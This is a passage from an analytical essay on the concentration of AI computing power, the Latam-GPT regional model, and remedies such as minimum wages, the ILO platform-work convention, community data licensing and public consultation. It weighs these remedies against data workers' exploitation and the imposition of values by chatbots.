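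### Who owns the computing power

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, most of which are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used customs records to estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up there. About 10% had gone to China and about 18% to the rest of the world.

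Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity. The chips also come from very few firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

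A country without data centres can still use AI, since a university in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own figures on where supercomputers are located. But a chip owner with few competitors can demand better terms. If only one company's AI service works with a Lima hospital's records, the hospital may have to pay whatever the company asks and let it keep patients' data. Alan Wertheimer's comparison with a fair market explains what is wrong here, because the price depends on the hospital's lack of alternatives.

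Market concentration does not prove that a few firms set the values of AI. Nvidia may sell the most chips because its chips are the best, and the big cloud companies compete with one another. But some firms do try to keep customers from leaving. Kwet reports that Microsoft tried to prevent African governments from using Linux, a free operating system, in ministries and schools. The same complaint would apply to a product with no moral outlook, such as a spreadsheet.

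### From few suppliers to imposed values

The critics' argument from concentration to imposed values runs as follows:

1. A few firms supply the leading AI models, so people have few alternatives.
2. Without alternatives, people can't avoid their supplier's default values.
3. When people can't avoid values and had no say in choosing them, someone is imposing those values on them.

If all three claims are true, market concentration causes both economic exploitation and the imposition of values, and a more competitive market might reduce both. The third claim nearly repeats the definition of value imposition, so the argument depends on the other two. Whether those are true depends on what people can buy, download and change.

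### Alternatives to the leading models

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A person with a copy can run and retrain it, and the developer can't alter or withdraw it later. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, and about seven for a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that some private tests may exaggerate it because the outside services that run open models for testers can make them perform worse.

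Even an eight-month gap would hardly affect the woman in Addis Ababa, since a model from early 2026 can discuss a job abroad well enough. It would matter much more to a bank whose attackers have newer models than its defenders do.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so a ministry that distrusts American firms has an alternative. But China requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often follow the government's position on subjects such as Taiwan. A ministry in Peru can choose between American and Chinese defaults, but nobody in Peru had a say in setting either.

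Customers can also change a model's behaviour without switching suppliers. A clinic can give a chatbot standing instructions to ask who else in the family should take part in a decision. If the model is open-weight, the clinic can also retrain it, as Jacaranda Health did to create UlizaLlama. That model now serves expectant mothers who speak Swahili, according to SpaceDaily.

These options best suit organisations with engineers and money. Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, needs about 140 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory just to hold its weights, according to a copy of its documentation on Hugging Face. That is far more than an ordinary computer has. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the leading ones within a year.

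Organisations that can't buy chips usually rent them, often from the same few firms. Kwet's objection to programs on a corporation's servers holds when the firm also runs the software, but a ministry that rents only the machine and installs a downloaded model decides what the machine runs. The cloud company can raise the rent or end the contract, but it can't rewrite the model's answers. The ministry may therefore depend economically on a foreign firm and still control its model's values.

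Language limits people's choices more than cost does. El Español's *Latam GPT se hace realidad* (2026) reports an estimate that Spanish makes up about 4% of the text used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%. Languages such as Quechua have far less. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested models with quiz questions about popular and social culture in Latin American countries, and found that the models did better on the culture of Spain. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026) argues that foreign models serve Latin America adequately for coding and mathematics but do worse where local context matters. A programmer in Santiago has dozens of models to choose from, but for a Quechua speaker the claim that few suppliers leave few alternatives is close to true.

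### When an institution chooses for everyone

Institutions often choose the supplier for the people who live with the result. Kwet points out that poor pupils in the global South often depend on a government or company for a device, so someone else chooses their software. He also reports that Microsoft offered to collect data on South African pupils "for the lifecycle of the user", starting at school and continuing into adulthood for those who kept their accounts.

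Pupils who must use their ministry's chatbot have no more choice if the ministry picked from twenty suppliers than if it picked from two. Even a monopolist's chatbot imposes little on someone who can close it. Concentration matters most between these extremes. A ministry that can choose among several suitable products can make a supplier change its defaults by threatening to leave, while a ministry with only one option has to accept them. Officials may also prefer the defaults or not care about them, so Slobodian's point about local intermediaries applies here too.

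### Competing products with the same values

A market can have many suppliers and still offer little variety. Farmers call a field with a single crop a monoculture, and in 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the word to algorithms. In their model of hiring, each employer does better by using the most accurate algorithm available, but when all of them use the same one, they can make worse decisions as a group. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether separate systems that share components fail the same people, and found that sharing training data reliably made this more likely. An applicant whom one system wrongly rejects might then be rejected elsewhere too.

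Chatbot developers collect much of the same text from the web, use similar training methods, and sometimes train a new model on answers from a competitor's model. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers were variations on time as a river or a weaver. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with language models from four competing companies, all with access to the web. The researchers asked about news events, using English and local languages, from both the United States and the countries concerned. The models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines did.

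This evidence is about sources more than values, though the newspapers a model draws on affect whose account of a strike it repeats. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a reader in Bolivia who disliked one would probably have gained little by switching to another.

Competition can lead firms to offer similar products. The economist Peter Steiner showed this for radio in 1952, and his reasoning also applies to chatbots. Suppose 80 of every 100 people want advice addressed to them alone, 20 want advice that involves the household, and nobody uses a chatbot of the other kind. If three competing firms all serve the majority, each gets about 27 customers. A firm that switched to the minority would get only 20, so none switches. A single company that owned all three chatbots would use one to serve the minority, because it would then have 100 customers instead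 of 80. If five competing firms all served the majority, each would get only 16 customers, so one could gain by switching to the minority.

Unlike a radio station, one chatbot can give both kinds of advice, so the real market is less rigid than the example. But its developer still has to choose a default and pay to test alternatives. The example suggests that going from one supplier to three could narrow the range of values on offer, and going from three to ten could widen it.

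When chatbots share the same values, their users may have no way to avoid those values, even though no single company has made them unavoidable. If every café owner in a town separately decides to close at six, night workers have nowhere to go, yet each owner can fairly say that the others could have stayed open. Similarly, each AI company chose its own defaults and owes its users some justification for them, but the lack of alternatives results from all the companies' choices together. Breaking up the largest company would not give users an alternative if its successors kept the same training text and guidelines.

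### Latam-GPT

Some governments and researchers have responded to the lack of suitable models by building their own. Singaporean researchers released SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, in 2023. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with partners across Latin America. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented it as a step towards technological and cultural sovereignty.

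Latam-GPT cost about $550,000 to develop. CENIA contributed about $300,000 and CAF, the region's development bank, contributed $250,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities*. Amazon provided the cloud for the first version and says that it cut the training time from 25 days to 9, according to La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026). In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to contribute $250,000 in cloud credits, as much as CAF had. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Latam-GPT already runs on Microsoft's cloud. CENIA also plans to train it on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, but so far the project has depended on Amazon and Microsoft, two of the five firms that own most of the world's AI computing power.

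The weights also began abroad, because CENIA started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and continued its training on regional text. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, told El Español that sovereignty lies in having regional weights, data and architecture, which people can audit and no foreign company can change at will, and not only in owning hardware. This gives the region more control, although the weights are only partly regional and Meta's licence still applies to them.

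More than 100 professionals from 60 institutions in 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes sources including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Computer Weekly's *Latam-GPT* reports that the project obtained its text under explicit permissions and licences, which addresses much of the complaint about taking data without consent. The project used a language model to help judge which text to include, and removed material it considered toxic, such as fake news and discrimination. That filter requires value judgements, even if local staff made them. The model's documentation does not identify the people who wrote the examples for its final training or give their pay, so it doesn't show whether the project treated its data workers better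 than commercial firms treat theirs.

CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any test results, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests for *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026). He compared Latam-GPT with the Llama model it is based on and with two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The table gives the percentage of answers marked correct.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
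|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics, in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT gained about two points on regional culture and lost nearly sixteen on general reasoning. The gain is small, and the culture test comes from CENIA's own project, so it may resemble the text the model was trained on. A school that uses one chatbot for every subject would have good reason to choose a foreign model, which supports the claim that buyers have few good alternatives.

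The tests cover food, festivals, geography and public figures, but not advice. A model could answer every question about Peruvian festivals correctly and still tell a young woman that moving abroad is her decision alone. Since the weights of Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 are both public, anyone with enough computing power could ask both models whether she should move and see whether training on regional text changed the answer.

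Araujo suggests that Latin America might do better to publish good cultural data for every developer to use. This would probably make foreign models fit the region better at little cost to it, and the data would stay useful after Latam-GPT became obsolete. But companies in California and Hangzhou would get the region's text for free and still decide what their models did with it, so people in the region would have no more say in the models' values than before.

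### A national model with a local elite's values

Suppose a government buys its own chips, pays local engineers and annotators well, and trains a model from scratch on the country's own text, so that no foreign company earns anything. A committee of lawyers and professors in the capital writes the model's rules, and every rural court has to follow its advice in land disputes. The committee favours individual ownership, as most people in the capital do. Highland villages hold pasture in common and settle disputes in an assembly, and they now lose cases that the assembly would have decided in their favour. The villagers can vote in national elections, but they are a small minority and the committee is unelected.

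The villagers have still had another group's values imposed on them, even though the government has removed every economic ground for complaint against foreign technology firms. This kind of rule has existed in Latin America since its independence from Spain. For most of the twentieth century, Peru barred illiterate citizens from voting, so many Quechua speakers had no vote in choosing their Spanish-speaking governments.

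Nobody has to use Latam-GPT, and anyone with the hardware can retrain it, so it does not impose values in this way. But its makers designed it for Spanish, Portuguese and English. Durán calls adding Indigenous languages an ethical and technical priority and promises it for later versions. Until then, a court that adopted the model would serve Quechua speakers in a language other than their own.

CENIA leads the technical work, and organisations that use the model set their own rules for its use. In the long term, Durán hopes a committee of experts will guide the model's development with feedback from industry, and that universities, governments and companies will all take part. He thinks this would keep strategic decisions out of politics. It would protect the model from a president who wanted it to praise him, but it would also leave voters with no control over the committee's decisions.

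## Which remedies fix which wrong

Durán hopes a committee of experts will guide Latam-GPT. That would change who steers the model without changing anyone's pay. If most remedies, like this one, fix only one of the two wrongs, the separation objection is right that exploitation and value imposition need different remedies. But if some remedies fix both, critics have a practical reason to attack the two wrongs together.

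### Redistribution, recognition and representation

Nancy Fraser, whom Young accused of setting economics against culture, matched remedies to two kinds of injustice in *From Redistribution to Recognition?* (1995). For economic injustice, such as exploitation and poverty, she proposed redistribution, which can mean transferring income, reorganising work or putting investment under democratic control. For cultural injustice, such as being invisible or despised in a society's dominant culture, she proposed recognition, which means respecting people's identities and ways of life. She later gave the example of a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop for him. A higher salary wouldn't help him, and more respect wouldn't help a white factory worker who loses his job because of a corporate merger.

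Fraser thinks that many groups suffer both injustices, and that the remedies can then conflict. Redistribution tends to make differences between groups matter less, while recognition draws attention to them. For example, raters in Kampala who want equal pay would like employers to ignore where they live, but they need employers to consider it if they also want a say about Ugandan manners.

Fraser also separates affirmative remedies, which correct unfair outcomes, from transformative ones, which change the arrangements that produce those outcomes. A government that topped up raters' wages every year would correct an outcome. If the raters owned the platform and set its prices, they might not need the top-up. She prefers transformative remedies, partly because repeated corrections can make recipients seem to be getting special favours, which adds a cultural injustice to the economic one.

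Value imposition doesn't quite fit either kind of injustice. A company could teach its chatbot to speak respectfully of households that make decisions together without consulting any of them. The woman in Addis Ababa would gain recognition but still have no say. In 2005 Fraser added a political dimension, representation, which concerns who takes part in decisions. One failure of representation, which she calls misframing, happens when people draw a political community's boundaries so that they wrongly exclude others. An Ethiopian user has no vote in the country that regulates OpenAI and no seat in the company. A Kenyan labeller can't vote in that country either, though its laws affect what OpenAI owes its contractors' workers. Misframing can therefore contribute to both exploitation and value imposition.

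Fraser's goal is "participatory parity", meaning that people can deal with one another as peers. Leslie, Katell and colleagues use the same phrase in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review for Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They think early research on data justice focused too much on economics and relied too heavily on Western ideas, and they want affected people to help set the standards for data work.

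### Wages, unions and liable clients

A legal minimum wage is the most direct remedy for low pay, but it doesn't change the client's guidelines. For people paid by the task, the law also has to count waiting time. In Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), gig workers around the world described waiting without pay for 30% to 50% of their working hours. Those workers were waiting for orders, but raters also wait for tasks. A rater who earns $6 for each hour of rating and spends 40% of her shift waiting earns $3.60 for each hour of her shift.

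Higher pay for raters could somewhat affect a model's values. Fraser points out that a remedy for one injustice can sometimes reduce another, as when better wages for women make it easier for them to leave bad marriages. Better pay might likewise make raters less afraid to disagree with the client, but the hidden tests would still filter out their dissenting answers. If wages rose a lot, the client might also replace its raters with an AI judge or move the work to a country with a lower minimum wage.

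Joint and several liability allows a worker to claim everything she is owed from any of the liable companies. If a contractor in Nairobi owes a labeller $3,000 and goes bankrupt, she can collect all of it from the client. Clients then have a reason to avoid contractors whose prices are too low to cover legal wages. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants this liability to apply throughout the subcontracting chain and to cover all of a platform worker's terms and conditions. Like a minimum wage, this liability would not change the advice a chatbot gives.

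A union can bargain about more than money. It could insist, for example, that platforms stop treating raters' disagreement about respect for elders as an error. Raters like the one in Kampala would then keep their jobs, but the client might still train the chatbot to follow the majority. The union would also represent only the raters, not the people who ask the chatbot for advice.

### The new law on platform work

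In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first international convention on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, advised the workers' side during the negotiations. The convention covers online work and self-employed people, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work it addresses.

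The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would have helped Juan, the Venezuelan worker who lost his account and the money in it without learning why. Under the convention, a worker can ask for a written explanation when an automated decision seriously harms his access to work. He can also ask for a review if the platform closes his account or withholds money, and the platform must involve a human in that review. De Stefano reads this as requiring someone who can look at the facts and reverse the decision, because rerunning the same software would probably give the same result.

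The convention does less about low pay. It requires a minimum wage only for platform workers who are employees, and asks governments to consider one for the self-employed. It places duties on governments, which must regulate platforms and intermediaries, but none on the client who requests the work. An outsourcing company whose employees label text in an office may not count as a platform, because the definition requires a platform to organise work through automated decision-making. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* welcomes the broad scope but says that labour groups had to give up some of their demands. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027.

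The convention's most useful provision against imposed values requires governments to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly, in line with basic rights at work. De Stefano argues that governments must therefore promote collective bargaining over these systems, including how they evaluate workers. For raters, evaluation includes the hidden test and its preferred answers. If courts accept his argument, a union could use the convention to bargain about what counts as a wrong answer. The right to a review is less useful here, because a reviewer in Kampala might confirm that the software had applied the client's guidelines correctly, and the rater would get a full explanation but still lose her account.

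The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave governments until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444.hu, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting another directive late, so countries that missed this deadline may also be fined.

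The EU's platform work directive presumes that platform workers are employees if the company directs and controls their work, which would entitle many of them to a minimum wage and sick pay. It also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, with joint and several liability "where appropriate". The platform shares that liability with its subcontractors, so an AI company that only buys ratings from a platform may still owe the raters nothing. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* shows that the directive covers only work performed inside the EU, so it could protect a rater in Sofia but not one in Kampala who does the same tasks for the same client.

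### Kenya's courts and parliament

Kenya's courts have gone furthest towards making a client answer for its contractor's workers. In the 2024 ruling that let the Facebook moderators sue Meta, the Court of Appeal rejected the company's argument that it had no activities in Kenya and was not their direct employer. But the judges refused to suspend the dismissals and keep the moderators on salary until the end of the case, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* describes an order that, despite the headline, only required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The case was in court again on 19 October 2026, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports, with no decision yet on whether Meta owes the moderators anything.

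A win could bring a lot of money to people who badly need it. The moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The article also reports that Sama planned to dismiss 1,108 people after Meta ended a large contract in April 2026. It does not link the decision to the lawsuits, but liability for past harm would not have saved those jobs, because it does not oblige a client to keep sending work.

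Kenya's parliament has moved more slowly. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill would redefine "employee" and "employer" in law and set out the responsibilities of outsourcing firms, according to Radio Generation's *National Assembly invites public views on Business Laws Amendment Bill*. Labour leaders say the draft shields multinational companies from accountability. It could do so if it made the outsourcing firm the only employer, because workers would then find it harder to argue that the client also employed them. The bill had reached its second reading by July 2026. The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* reports that a judge dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers against the bill because parliament had not yet passed it.

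Kenya also had a bill on AI itself. According to *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre*, an opinion article in The Standard, it would have created an advisory committee with members from government, business and civil society but no guaranteed seat for workers. The committee might have discussed both wages and values, though it could only have given advice. Kevin Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill* (2026) reports that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October 2026 because its penalties and compliance rules might hold back local innovation.

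### Royalties for data and control of data

European data protection law relies mainly on individual consent. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) welcome the law's claim that data protection is a fundamental right, but they doubt that consent can work at the scale of current data collection. Companies combine so many sources that they can make decisions about a person from data she never agreed to share, and deleting one app does little to prevent this. Couldry and Mejias discuss the legal scholar Julie Cohen's proposal to limit how far companies may combine separate sets of data, which would conflict directly with the purpose for which many companies collect it. A group that holds something companies want may be better able to bargain than an individual.

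Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, focuses mainly on money. It pays people in poor Indian communities to record speech and do other language tasks. In 2023 Perrigo reported in TIME that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, almost 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and passed the proceeds on to workers whenever it resold their data. If a woman earned $25 for reading Kannada sentences aloud for five hours, and Karya later sold the recordings to four more companies, it would pay her again, whereas an ordinary labelling company would keep that income.

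Karya therefore addresses both low pay and the taking of data. A worker's recordings may also help a program understand people who speak as she does. But if a buyer builds a telephone assistant for farmers, that company decides what advice the assistant gives. The arrangement Perrigo describes gives workers wages and resale income, but no vote on who may buy the recordings or what buyers may build with them. In Fraser's terms, it is a generous affirmative remedy, because it redistributes the proceeds but leaves the buyers in charge.

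Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, prioritised control of its data. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases and collected more than 300 hours in ten days, enough to build its own speech-recognition program. Karen Hao described the project in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku licenses its data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within the contributors' consent and return the benefits to Māori people. The licence draws on the idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which Te Hiku looks after the recordings without owning them.

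According to a 2021 article in *Wired*, an American company had offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for recordings. Te Hiku objected mainly because the company would have controlled what happened to the language afterwards. The pay was good by almost any standard, and most of Te Hiku's own contributors were unpaid, so judging only by pay would suggest that the American company treated the speakers better.

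Te Hiku's control has limits. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech-recognition program, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio collected from the internet, so Te Hiku could protest but could not refuse. Speech recognition also involves fewer moral choices than a chatbot. Te Hiku can prevent a company from using Te Hiku's recordings to monitor phone calls, but it has no influence on what ChatGPT tells a Māori teenager about leaving home. Māori people who disagree with what Te Hiku considers a benefit also need some way to challenge it, as members of any group with a guardian do.

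The Nwulite Obodo licence, which African researchers designed for language data, lets people in developing countries use the data on open terms and requires others to share benefits, which could help fund the next dataset. But a company that has paid can build anything the licence allows, so contributors who want a say in the product have to write that into the licence.

### More competition

Competition law can make it easier to leave an app. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let users of smaller messaging services exchange messages with its own users. Under a similar rule in Kenya, the tailor in Mombasa could move to an app with better data terms and keep her customers. She would still receive nothing for the data the first company had already taken.

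Competition authorities can sometimes obtain money too. South Africa's Competition Commission finished an inquiry into digital platforms and the news media in November 2025, and Google agreed to a support package worth about 688 million rand. This partly addressed publishers' concern that technology firms had profited from their work, but it did not give South African readers a say in how chatbots describe events such as strikes.

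Competition law can even be an obstacle for data workers. If 50 self-employed raters agree never to work for less than $6 an hour, the law may treat them as 50 businesses fixing prices. European Commission guidelines from 2022 let many self-employed people without employees bargain together. The ILO convention also requires countries that ratify it to respect collective bargaining on platforms, whatever the workers' employment status.

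More competition gives users more choice of values only if the competitors' values differ. A law that opened the market to a cooperative in Addis Ababa might therefore give users there more choice than a law that split an American company into three.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. They voted in Polis, a program that finds groups of people who vote alike and scores each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A rule that 90% of one group and 80% of another support scores about 0.72, while a rule that 95% of the first and 30% of the second support scores about 0.29. This prevents a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But a rule that matters only to 25 people in 1,000 may still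 fail, because they are too few to form a group.

About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic did not use the full set of public rules for its commercial chatbot, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

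In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public. For its 2025 survey, it asked people in 19 countries to rank answers to contested questions and explain their choices. Its researchers found that these rankings mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec and used the disagreements to suggest changes. OpenAI adopted some and rejected others.

These exercises changed a few rules, which is more influence than most users ever have. Anthropic's participants were all Americans, so the exercise excluded the people critics of imposed values worry about most. OpenAI's survey was broader, but the company still chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. In both cases, survey respondents could expect at most a fee for their time and no share in the product. A company could recruit respondents through a platform that underpays its workers, and so exploit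 people while asking for their opinion.

In The Ideas Letter, Slobodian describes AI constitutions as part of a wider attempt by technology firms to win public consent, because losing legitimacy limits their power. This may explain why even non-binding consultation can achieve something. A company that publishes what people asked for and then ignores it may damage its reputation. The damage is likely to be smallest when the people it ignores live far from its main customers.

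### Testing models where people use them

Suppose the health ministry that bought the Oslo firm's model asks local nurses and former patients to test it before any clinic has to use it. They write 200 situations and find its advice unacceptable in 50 of them, mostly because the model tells a patient about a terminal illness before telling the family. The firm replies that these answers are correct under its rules, so the ministry knows the disagreement is about values.

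The discovery helps patients only if the ministry can act on it. A contract could let the ministry withhold payment until the firm changes the rule, or let each clinic choose its own rule. But a patient who wants to know before her relatives do might dislike the ministry's rule as much as another patient dislikes the firm's, and she needs a way to tell the nurse. A good group of testers would include people like her, who may disagree with the head of their household or hospital.

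Testing is also work. If the ministry doesn't pay the nurses, it gets their judgement for free, and if the firm keeps the 200 test situations, it gets useful training data too. A remedy for imposed values could then add to the economic complaint. The ministry could prevent this at a small cost by paying the nurses and keeping ownership of the test situations.

### Remedies that move decisions

The table compares the remedies against three economic complaints (low pay, the taking of data and concentrated markets) and against the imposition of values.

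| Remedy | Low pay | Taking of data | Concentrated markets | Value imposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Yes, if the law covers the worker and the work stays | No | No | No |
| Liability of the client | Helps workers collect what they are owed | No | No | No |
| Collective bargaining | Yes | Only for workers' own data | No | Partly, if it covers scoring and guidelines |
| Higher pay with royalties, as at Karya | Yes | Yes, by payment | No | No |
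| Community control of data, as at Te Hiku | Only if the licence requires payment | Yes, if companies can't get similar data elsewhere | Slightly, by helping local developers | Partly, for products that need the data |
| Competition law | Sometimes, if more employers compete for workers | Partly, by making it easier to refuse | Yes | Only if competitors offer different values |
| Public consultation | No | No | No | Partly, if the company accepts the answers |
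| Local testing | No | No | No | Partly, if a bad result can stop the purchase |

Most of the remedies clearly help with one wrong and do little or nothing for the other, as the separation objection predicts. Collective bargaining and community control of data could help with both. They can give people a power to refuse that a company has to respect, and people can use that power to ask for money, different rules or both. For example, raters can strike, and Te Hiku can withhold its recordings. Competition law gives customers a weaker form of this power, because they can refuse only by leaving.

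In the invented land registry, an elected board took over the rules about farms but not the raters' wages. Suppose the government now gives the board authority over the whole contract. The board could raise pay to $6 an hour and keep its rule about leaving the farm with whoever works it, so one reform would repair both wrongs. But it might decide not to raise pay, since the extra $8 million a year would come from taxpayers or higher fees. A majority that doesn't live on the raters' wages could easily vote for the advice it likes and leave those wages low.

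Raters who controlled the contract would be tempted to give themselves good pay and write rules that suited only them. Two separate remedies could be combined, with raters gaining a right to bargain over their pay and an elected board writing the rules. Alternatively, some of the board's seats could be reserved for raters. If they held three of fifteen seats, they could take part in budget discussions, but they would still need the votes of five other members to get a raise.
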